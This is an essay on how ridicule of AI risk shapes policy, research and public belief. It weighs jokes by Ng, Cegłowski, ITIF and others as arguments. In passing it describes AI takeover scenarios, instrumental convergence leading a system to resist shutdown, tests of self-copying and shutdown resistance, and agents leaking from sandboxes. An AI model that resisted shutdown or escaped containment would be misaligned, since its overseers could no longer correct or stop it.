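# How ridicule of AI risk affects policy and the standing of research

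## What is being mocked, and how does mockery differ from criticism?

AI risk is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe, including human extinction. Scientists and philosophers have proposed versions of it since the early 1950s. It now motivates much of the field of AI safety, which covers technical and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. For about two decades, journalists, scientists, executives and politicians have often joked about the claim, likened it to a religion and equated it with its strangest thought experiments. If this ridicule has had effects, they should show up in laws, research budgets, careers and what people believe. Looking for those effects requires identifying what people are mocking and distinguishing their jokes from their other objections.

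### The argument in outline

The basic argument for AI risk is that AI systems may come to outperform people at most kinds of work, including planning and persuasion, and may pursue goals that nobody intended. If both happen, people may no longer be able to correct the systems or switch them off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "loss of control" for this outcome, in which advanced systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

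*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer version. It uses "existential risk" to mean chiefly the risk of human extinction, though other philosophers include any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument begins with the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the story to show how a machine might follow an instruction to the letter and produce a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that certain intermediate goals are useful whatever a system's final goal, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping the final goal unchanged. A system could therefore resist being switched off without malice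 or fear of death, simply because it had worked out that it could not finish its task afterwards. The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could do so repeatedly and soon far exceed human abilities. On this argument, by the time people notice that the system is not doing what they meant, it has reasons to resist correction and the means to succeed.

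One could reject the argument at several points. Abilities might level off, engineers might find that capable systems are easy to direct, or failures might come early and be small enough to fix. But the short version of the argument does not depend on Good's explosion, so someone who finds that step fanciful has not yet answered the rest. Swoboda and colleagues also distinguish a separate route to catastrophe, in which people use AI to build weapons such as new pathogens, and the AI needs no goals of its own.

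In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), the mathematician Alan Turing told BBC radio listeners that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them at some stage "to take control". He did not explain why their aims would clash with ours. He expected great opposition to building them, and for the takeover itself he referred his audience to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), so one of the earliest serious statements of the idea drew on a satire. After Good, the most persistent advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who worked mostly online and outside universities. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to academic readers, and Russell published a book in 2019. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI rests, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.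 That May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

Eminent signatures do not make the argument sound, and the evidence for it is incomplete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes assessing loss of control as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. Experiments can measure component abilities, such as whether a system copies itself or resists shutdown, without showing that any current system could escape control altogether. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that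 do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The claim is easy to ridicule because nobody can point to the catastrophe unless it has already happened.

### Rationalists and effective altruists

Much of the mockery targets two overlapping groups, and a reader who has never encountered them will not understand it.

The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded and for which he wrote much of the early material. Its members try to reason better than people ordinarily do by studying cognitive biases, attaching numerical probabilities to their beliefs and arguing in public at great length. Many AI risk arguments took shape there, as did Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that critics now use, along with Bostrom's older paperclip maximizer, as shorthand for the whole subject. Hostile writers seldom omit that Yudkowsky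 also wrote a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction. Duncan (2026) mentions it in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, as does Johnson (2026) in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*. The community does not hold a single view of AI, and Johnson, a critic of it, acknowledges that some rationalists want development to go faster. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's best-known bloggers, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. People who give such estimates get called "doomers", a usually hostile word for those who think an AI catastrophe is likely, even though Alexander's estimate makes human survival more likely than extinction.

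Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026) trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The founders judged charities by how many lives each dollar saved. Johnson's description of the movement as one that spends on threats to the whole species instead of on the lives of the poor fits these origins badly, but it does fit a later shift. People who count lives this way may conclude that even a modest chance of extinction outweighs almost everything else. Many of them took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often in safety work, and EA donors became a large source of money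 for AI safety research. In a 2024 survey cited by Nolan and Forlini, 70% of members leaned left, nearly 69% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. Such a group is easy to caricature, and in September 2026 senior American officials began attacking it by name.

Neither group owns the argument. Turing had been dead for half a century before either of them existed.

### Criticism, satire, ridicule and cult framing

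Substantive criticism gives reasons that a defender can check. One common criticism is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does through misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues restate this as an argument with premises that can be tested. The premises are that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future, and that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harm. On investment, the philosophers agree that funding for generative AI rose steeply, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and may also explain the fear. They also observe that criticism of AI risk has appeared mostly in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, and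 seldom in scholarly journals. Writers and speakers in those places tend to mix reasons with jokes.

Satire criticizes its target through exaggeration, parody or irony. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) asks readers to imagine that governments had never paid experienced aviation engineers to study drones hitting passenger jets. The money instead goes to new graduates and eccentric bloggers, called "Drone Safety Researchers", who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs, fly drones into people and end all life on earth.

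Ridicule treats a claim or a person as laughable, with or without a reason. In *Confrontation and Ridicule*, the philosopher Jan Albert van Laar (2008) describes how it works in an argument. The critic changes an opinion or puts it in a different setting, commits to the claim that the original is as indefensible as the new version, and invites a laugh. His example is a Dutch researcher annoyed by rules that halt construction work for nesting bank swallows, who remarked that builders need not give way to every house sparrow. The researcher had replaced a bird that is rare in the Netherlands with a very common one.

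In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes the ending of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander coauthored, alongside Tom Lehrer's cheerful 1959 song about nuclear annihilation. In that ending, an AI releases biological weapons and drones kill the survivors. Pinker's first heading is "Really? Really?", and he notes that, by Alexander's odds, extinction is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. This is ridicule, but it opens a long essay, and Pinker includes the passage he mocks, so readers can judge whether it deserves mockery.

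Cult framing presents people who hold a view as members of a cult or an apocalyptic religion. Johnson calls rationalists an "eschatological movement" awaiting a "Machine God". Gyges (2026) makes the charge in the title, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, and describes everyone in the field outside the core group as, in effect, a smokescreen for it. This makes the framing very hard to answer, because an outside scientist's agreement then counts as further concealment. Even a true story about a community's sexual or religious habits would not settle whether people can control a machine more capable than themselves. It could still matter, because most citizens cannot check the technical argument and have to decide whom to trust. Duncan attacks the rationalists' history on grounds of trust.

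### When a joke carries an argument

Logicians call the fallacious form of mockery an appeal to ridicule. As *Appeal to Ridicule*, on the website Logically Fallacious, describes it, one person claims that X is true, and another makes X look ridiculous by misrepresenting it, then concludes that X is false. Hubert Marraud's *La argumentación por el ridículo* (2017) quotes a London magazine of 1792 as saying that a well-timed "horse-laugh" could "baffle the most solid argument" in a coffee-house. Laughter is poor evidence against a claim because, as Palomar College's *Appeal to Humor* points out, people also laugh at a clever turn of phrase, or because everyone around them is laughing.

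A joke can still contain an argument. A reductio ad absurdum refutes a claim by showing that something untenable follows from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* includes looser forms, in which what follows is merely implausible or ridiculous, as in "if that is true, then pigs can fly". Greenwood's joke about dogs has this structure. The implied argument is that if it is sensible to let people who fear superintelligent AI lead the regulation of AI, then it would have been sensible to let people who fear superintelligent dogs lead the regulation of drones. Since the second would have been absurd, the argument concludes that the first is not sensible either.

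The logic is valid, but the argument works only if the two cases are alike. Nobody is trying to breed superintelligent dogs, whereas AI developers, as Bengio and colleagues record, have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centers on the bet that computing power will keep mattering. Someone who takes AI risk seriously can fairly say that the analogy fails there. But Greenwood also complains that money and attention have gone to young enthusiasts while experienced safety engineers go unheard, and that complaint doesn't depend on the analogy.

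Mockery can also target the reasoning behind a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. Marraud cites an example from Oliver Goldsmith's novel *The Vicar of Wakefield*. The vicar's wife sees no reason why her daughters should not marry rich men, since two neighbors' daughters have done so. The vicar agrees that there is no reason, just as there was none why Mr. Simpkins should win ten thousand pounds in the lottery while their own ticket drew a blank. His reply mocks her reasoning, but the girls may still marry well. Similarly, a good joke about one scenario or one forecaster's odds may expose weak support for AI risk without showing that AI is safe.

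Van Laar holds that fair ridicule must not mislead anyone about what the other person said or shut the discussion down early. He also thinks ridicule always violates the rules of reasonable discussion when it excludes the person as unfit to take part. Marraud rejects this last condition. He argues that anyone who asserts what is patently false, or argues in a patently defective way, has already broken the rules, and that exclusion can be a legitimate penalty. This disagreement matters for AI risk because people who mock the idea tend to think it is obviously false, while its defenders think the mockers have not examined it. Marraud suggests that a ridiculous thesis may be ignored in debate as long as nobody seriously asserts it. By that standard, ignoring AI risk was no longer legitimate by 2023 at the latest, when Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement about it, though it was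 still legitimate to argue against it, including with jokes.

### Stigma, the giggle factor and three audiences

The penalties Marraud has in mind are loss of credibility and disqualification from the debate. They become stigma when they outlast a particular exchange and attach to people because of what they study or believe. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in its preamble that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and gives this as a reason for its brevity. This is an interested party's testimony that stigma was felt, and it does not show that anyone lost a post or a grant.

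The giggle factor is the tendency of officials and scientists to laugh at a subject and so avoid it. The phrase is familiar from asteroid defense. Lyman (2003), in *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*, reports that Stefan Michalowski of the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development called it the biggest barrier his side faced. TheBlaze later quoted Jim Bridenstine, then the head of NASA, saying something similar. Unlike stigma, the giggle factor can keep people away from a subject without harming anyone's reputation. A minister may think well of an astronomer and still not want to be seen discussing asteroid impacts on television.

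Three audiences matter here, and their judgments can change independently. Researchers decide what to study, whom to hire and what to publish. Officials decide what to fund and regulate. The public decides what to believe, and some people vote based on those beliefs. The questions Swoboda and colleagues ask about the distraction argument apply equally to ridicule. For each audience, we can ask whether the supposed effect exists, whether ridicule caused it, and whether it would have the consequence people claim.

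Among researchers, good evidence that ridicule has an effect would include surveys in which scientists say they avoided the topic or hid their interest in it, and differences in hiring or funding between comparable people who did and did not work on it. A field's small size proves little, since its problems may have looked intractable or its arguments weak. For officials, the strongest evidence is a decision to drop a bill or cut a budget line, with records showing that embarrassment or contempt influenced the choice. A minister's sneer does not show that ridicule changed the outcome, because lobbying or fear of falling behind China may already have doomed the proposal. For the public, the clearest test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to read a joke, a sober criticism or neither, and then measures what they believe and what they are willing to say aloud. Polls taken before and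 after a burst of mockery are weaker evidence, because the news changes at the same time.

Officials can also mock a concern that much of the public shares. In September 2026, while American officials were mocking effective altruists as purveyors of doom, Nolan and Forlini cited a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

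## Who mocks AI risk, and what arguments do the jokes carry?

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%. The mockery began within days. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". A group of British peers, MPs and a bishop had written to the prime minister about superintelligence, and M. F. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, compared them to King Æthelred the Unready, who tried in 1009 to pray away a Viking army.

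People who mock AI risk often disagree with one another about AI. Some think it is too weak to be dangerous, some think it is so valuable that fear of it does harm, and others suspect AI companies of spreading the fear themselves. Their jokes therefore carry different arguments, and a good answer to one may not address another.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known joke about AI risk comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He told a San Francisco conference that worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

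An earlier version, from a 2015 interview published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, is longer and more careful. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, just as overcrowding might trouble Martian colonists. He objected that the problem was so distant that he did not know how to work on it productively. His argument has two premises, that the danger is distant and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Ng did not claim that the danger was imaginary, though people who know only the one-liner may think he did.

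A commenter in the 2015 online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* objected that Ng had picked a problem, overpopulation on Mars, that would be absurd to work on until several other things had happened. Overpopulating Mars would take rockets, settlements and generations of births, all slow and visible from Earth. The two sides disagree about whether dangerous AI would come with similar warning.

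Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials. An AI could do without humanity only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture, and they add that robotics is advancing more slowly than software. In their view, people could stop and reconsider at each step toward such an economy. Swoboda and colleagues find this unconvincing for any step after someone has built a superintelligence, since a system that plans and persuades better than people could probably get resources without their willing help. They have more sympathy for the idea that people could stop earlier, when deciding whether to build such a system at all, which is when many of the people issuing warnings want governments to act.

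The premise about timing has held up poorly. In 2015 Ng supported it with the example of machine translation. Programs had trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people did, so he concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He may have been right that people learn differently, since models still train on vastly more text than anyone could read, but that did not mean machines would keep performing worse than people.

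Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also thought in the mid-2010s that human-level AI was not near. He agreed then that important issues would arise when it came near, and thought people should discuss them but not yet act. In October 2026 he said he had no concerns about human extinction from AI (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Later that month, at a panel in Seoul, he called AI takeover science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software development it only replays knowledge people have accumulated.

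That exception is very large because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software, so the self-improvement that I. J. Good described in 1965 would begin there. As of late 2026, AI systems have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nobody can now reasonably say that human-level performance in those fields is hundreds of years away. This does not show that the systems will seek power, or that they could run a copper mine. LeCun also argued in Seoul that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule humanity. If he is right, people will get warnings, but they will benefit only if they take the early ones seriously.

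Ng's second premise, that there is nothing to work on yet, has held up even less well. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun attributed recent incidents with rogue AI agents to leaky sandboxes. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, and a sandbox is the sealed computing environment meant to contain it. LeCun may well be right, and a leak is poor evidence that the agents had goals of their own. But containment is an ordinary engineering problem that engineers can work on now.

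### Stephen Hawking's cat

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, put more arguments into his jokes than anyone else. He gave a talk in Zagreb in October 2016 and posted the text on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". People still share it, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it to readers this June.

Cegłowski first states the case he means to attack, in six premises: thinking minds exist; they arise from ordinary physics; many kinds of mind are possible, including some far cleverer than ours; computers can still become much faster; an artificial mind would work at the speed of computers; and it would want to improve itself. He then imagines a robot comedian that rewrites its own code over a weekend and becomes so funny that everyone who hears it dies laughing. He says he offers this caricature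 to "vaccinate" his audience against the argument.

Many of Cegłowski's substantive objections are jokes too. In one, Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier, so superior intelligence does not guarantee control over a less intelligent creature. That is true, and it is a fair reply to anyone who treats intelligence as a kind of magic. However, another of his jokes undermines this one. The castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* cannot build a boat, even with a brilliant professor among them, because technical ability belongs to a whole civilization rather than a single mind. By that reasoning, comparing one cat with one physicist proves little. A society with veterinarians, breeders and factories that make cat carriers does control most of what happens to cats. AI developers run many copies of their systems at once and connect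 them to tools and to each other, so the society may be the better comparison.

Cegłowski also argues that an intelligent machine might be idle, like his former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who spent his time smoking and playing *World of Warcraft*. But the thesis of instrumental convergence does not require ambition, only a goal that the system pursues competently. A company whose AI behaved like the roommate would also retrain it until it did its work.

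His most quoted line calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because people enjoyed thinking about it but could not test it with the technology of the time. That was a strong complaint in 2016, but it is weaker now that experimenters can test some of the abilities involved, such as resistance to shutdown.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, thought Cegłowski's talk deserved a point-by-point answer. In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, Matthew Gray (2017) separated the question of whether the core idea is right from the question of how people should discuss it. This is useful because Cegłowski moves halfway through the talk from whether the argument is sound to what believing it does to people.

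### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, ridicules AI risk in the name of progress. It gave mock prizes to people it accused of obstructing innovation, naming the prizes after the Luddites, English workers who smashed textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2016) announced that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won the 2015 award with 27% of a month-long public vote among ten nominees. The other nominees included campaigners for a ban on killer robots, states that limited automatic license plate readers, and Ohio and other places that had banned red light cameras.

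ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither Elon Musk nor Hawking, the two people he named as alarmists, was a Luddite. But he argued that science-fiction scenarios frighten politicians and the public, which would probably erode support for research and slow the growth of jobs and wages. He found it ironic that Musk, who had talked of "summoning the demon", was also paying for research to make AI safe.

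One reply is that slowing a technology is sometimes right, as ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* argued under a headline to the effect that not all innovation is good. Atkinson's list put a possible threat to the human species in the same category as a veto on radio chips in driver's licenses, and neither the category nor the vote distinguished good objections from bad ones.

Atkinson also made a prediction that can be checked ten years later. Warnings about AI grew much louder after 2015, but investment soared. Fear may have slowed some projects, but it did not leave AI short of money.

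### Fear as advertising

Critics of the technology industry make nearly the opposite complaint. They think talk of doom brings the money in.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt made this case in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, a 2023 Techdirt article that summed up OpenAI's strategy as "The paranoia is the marketing". She drew on Joseph Bernstein's earlier argument that critics who claimed Facebook could make anybody believe anything were repeating the company's pitch to advertisers. By the same reasoning, warning that a firm's product might end the world makes the product sound very powerful. Ng's version concerns politics more than sales. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he regards the warnings as a public relations wave intended to shape regulation, and that he told a US Senate forum the same in 2023.

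The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna use mockery as a method against AI hype. On their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, they say they find the worst AI hype and "pop it with the sharpest needles". They call this "ridicule as praxis", meaning theory put into political practice. In a June 2025 interview on This Is Hell!, *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back*, one of them compared it to pointing out that the emperor has no clothes. On their account, chatbots are "text extrusion machines" that produce mediocre output and rely on stolen work and badly treated workers. They argue that awe, whether hopeful or fearful, helps the companies, and that laughter removes it. Their ridicule extends to AI safety, and the description of their November 16, 2026 episode on the American elections refers to "AI safety" grifters.

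But the comparison with the naked emperor works only if AI is unimpressive. That was easier to defend when chatbots mostly produced unreliable prose than it is now that they prove theorems. Even LeCun, who despises doom talk, exempts mathematics and software from his own dismissal of AI. The complaints about labor and stolen work would be just as serious if the machines were brilliant.

The science writer Philip Ball gives the most developed version of the marketing argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* in October 2026. He was dismayed that so few journalists covering Coxon and Hubinger asked where the two had got their beliefs. The journalists assumed that the people who make a technology must know it best. Ball says technology companies spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, which naturally makes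 the technology seem dangerous. He thinks the right response is to challenge this framing instead of arguing over probabilities.

This is a sound warning to journalists, but it has several weaknesses as an argument against the risk. A motive for making a claim does not make the claim false. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Manoj Sharma (2026) accept that Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman may support a slowdown for selfish reasons, but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The idea is also much older than the companies. Turing had nothing to sell when he raised it in 1951, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom, Hawking and Hinton, who left his post at Google to speak about the risk. A company that says its product could cause extinction also invites regulation, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that industries with dangerous products, such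 as tobacco and energy, have typically played down the dangers.

Ball answers part of this, since he thinks the industry's leaders now believe their own myth. But if they do, they are no longer running an advertising campaign and may simply be mistaken. Finding out whether they are requires examining the argument that Ball would prefer to set aside.

Robbins doubts the sincerity of the British letter writers in particular. Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Robbins argues that anyone who truly expected extinction would have to accept this logic, which the letter writers left out. Richards and colleagues make a similar argument about AI researchers, most of whom do not want governments to outlaw their chips. The argument works against someone who is nearly certain of doom, but someone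 who puts the chance at 5% or 10% can consistently want strict laws and refuse to risk a nuclear war, which would itself be a catastrophe.

### The record of failed prophecies

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has not ended. Weiss-Blatt expects that AI doomers, like members of doomsday cults, will never admit they were wrong when the catastrophe doesn't happen. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world".

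Her history is imprecise. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that electric companies bury their wires after a shock killed a lineman above the street. But nobody seems to have argued that railways would wipe out humanity. Skeptics also cite the Year 2000 computer bug. Programmers had spent years repairing it beforehand, so the uneventful night that followed is weak evidence that the bug was never dangerous.

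The loose history contains a respectable inductive argument. Clever people have often built persuasive theories of collapse, and those theories have usually been wrong. A participant in the online discussion of *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* gives the example of Marxist predictions that capitalism would destroy itself. This record is a reason to distrust long chains of reasoning, including the one that leads to AI catastrophe. A count of failed apocalypses proves much less. Another participant notes that "You only get one apocalypse, or zero," and nobody would be left to record a prediction of human extinction that came true.

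A fairer test would score people on their forecasts about AI itself. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that most predictions by people in the AI industry have been wrong and that working there makes them less reliable commentators. If so, the same doubt applies to everyone in the industry, including Ng, whose "hundreds of years" was also a forecast, and LeCun, who now heads his own company.

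Critics also tend to count proposals as predictions. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models gave no date for a disaster. Hinton said that year that machines smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so he cannot be proved wrong before 2043. Yudkowsky has generally declined to give dates, and critics can fairly complain that this makes his claims hard to refute. Probabilities are also hard to refute. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years expects humanity to survive the decade, so its survival would be only slight evidence against the estimate.

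### Distraction from present harms

Cegłowski ended his talk by warning of what happens when everybody "contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains". In 2017, Ng told Stanford Graduate School of Business that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the more serious problem of job losses. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. All three assume that concern about one danger leaves less concern for another.

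In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening sentences, about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies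 they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter.

As one would expect, the catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, though they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. They rose by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase is not statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

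One contrary result came from the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). The third and largest study repeated the question, and the difference was 0.11 in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. In every group of that study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

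Hoes called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced her results, in a passage quoted by the online post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, so she was hardly defending AI risk. Her experiments are strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias and jobs. But they measured opinions right after people read five headlines once, which is very different from months of news coverage.

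Campaigners seem to struggle to hold the public's attention with warnings of extinction, so the topic is unlikely to draw attention away from other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 respondents, observes that such warnings have not produced sustained public mobilization. Concern rises more when the message is about work, relationships or mental health.

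None of this evidence covers legislators or scientists, the people Richards and colleagues mainly have in mind. Parliaments pass a limited number of laws a year, and researchers have limited time. Swoboda and colleagues give one example against the distraction argument, though one governor's decisions can't settle the matter. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Richards and colleagues also raise a problem that no survey could resolve. A rule written to prevent extinction may get in the way of other aims, and legislators have to settle such conflicts law by law. For example, limits on publishing a model's inner workings might keep dangerous systems out of circulation but also make it harder to expose bias or challenge a monopoly.

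In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) asks why anyone should have to choose. He thinks the *Nature* editors overlooked the basic safety rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before one may ignore it. Dismissing an existential risk therefore requires extreme confidence, and he thinks the editors could not have had the expertise to be that confident about a question that divides leading scientists.

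### When sounding ridiculous is evidence

Many people dismiss AI risk only because it feels absurd, which is sometimes reasonable. Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO will land in two years. After an hour, their host can't find a flaw in their argument. The host should still shut the door, because everything about the visitors suggests that something has gone wrong, even if the host can't say what. Cegłowski calls this the outside view. The reasoning holds for any argument that seems too strange to be true, whether or not AI safety resembles a cult.

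*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* tries to spell out what reasons might lie behind the feeling that AI risk is ridiculous. Human prosperity has grown for some 12,000 years despite all kinds of disasters. Plausible theories often fail for reasons nobody foresaw. People who issue warnings may gain status or donations if they are believed. Science fiction also has a selection effect. False ideas seldom reach anyone if they are dull but get made into films if they are exciting, so among the ideas a person has heard of, those from films are somewhat more likely to be wrong.

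Experts' laughter is evidence of the same general kind, and Bayes' theorem shows how much it should change someone's beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) that AI will cause a global catastrophe this century, and then learns that experts laugh at the idea. To update, they multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that experts would laugh if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would laugh if it were false. The figures below are invented for illustration.

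| Who laughs | Chance of laughter if the claim is true | Chance of laughter if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of catastrophe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who have studied the claim | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Experts who have not studied it | 76% | 80% | 0.95 | 0.95% |

In the first case, the experts' laughter lowers the odds from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 990, because people who have examined a true and frightening claim rarely find it funny. In the second case, the experts are reacting to how the claim sounds, which is the same whether or not it is true, so their laughter lowers the estimate only from 1% to 0.95%. Counting more of these experts doesn't strengthen the evidence if they learned the joke from one another, because the calculation may multiply in a second ratio only for independent evidence.

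Experts who have studied AI risk disagree, which complicates the first row. Suppose another expert who has studied the claim is alarmed, and such alarm is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the two reactions are independent, we multiply 0.1 by 5, and the probability ends up near 0.5%. Someone who hears only one of these reactions will get a badly skewed answer.

Not all mockers fit neatly into the two rows. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a "science-fiction term" and that the young people who fear it at AI companies are naive and do no real engineering. Few people alive know more about how learning algorithms work, but neither that expertise nor his remarks about the age and habits of AI company staff show that he has studied whether people could control a system that outperformed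 them. Cegłowski is not an AI researcher, but he set out the premises and attacked each in turn, so his mockery belongs closer to the first row than his profession would suggest.

Several people who discussed the formalized argument said that once a mocker has given reasons, the laughter itself should lose most of its weight. A sense of the ridiculous helps someone decide whether a claim is worth examining, but after examining it they should rely mainly on the reasons, because counting the laughter again would count the same evidence twice. Cegłowski's talk opens with an example from 1945, when somebody asked whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists at Los Alamos could easily have dismissed the question, but they did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. As Cegłowski points out, they could trust the result because they understood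 the laws involved, and nobody has comparable laws for machine intelligence.

Price's rule also affects how far the probability has to fall before people may stop looking at a risk. He uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. If people lower their estimate to 0.1% after hearing the best-informed ridicule, that is still ten thousand times the limit. Richards and colleagues distrust this reasoning, which reminds them of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even a tiny probability decisive. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. But his rule doesn't determine how much to spend on a risk. Someone who settles on 0.1% still has to weigh AI against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which Richards and colleagues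 think deserve the attention more.

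## How did Roko's basilisk and the paperclip maximizer come to stand for AI risk?

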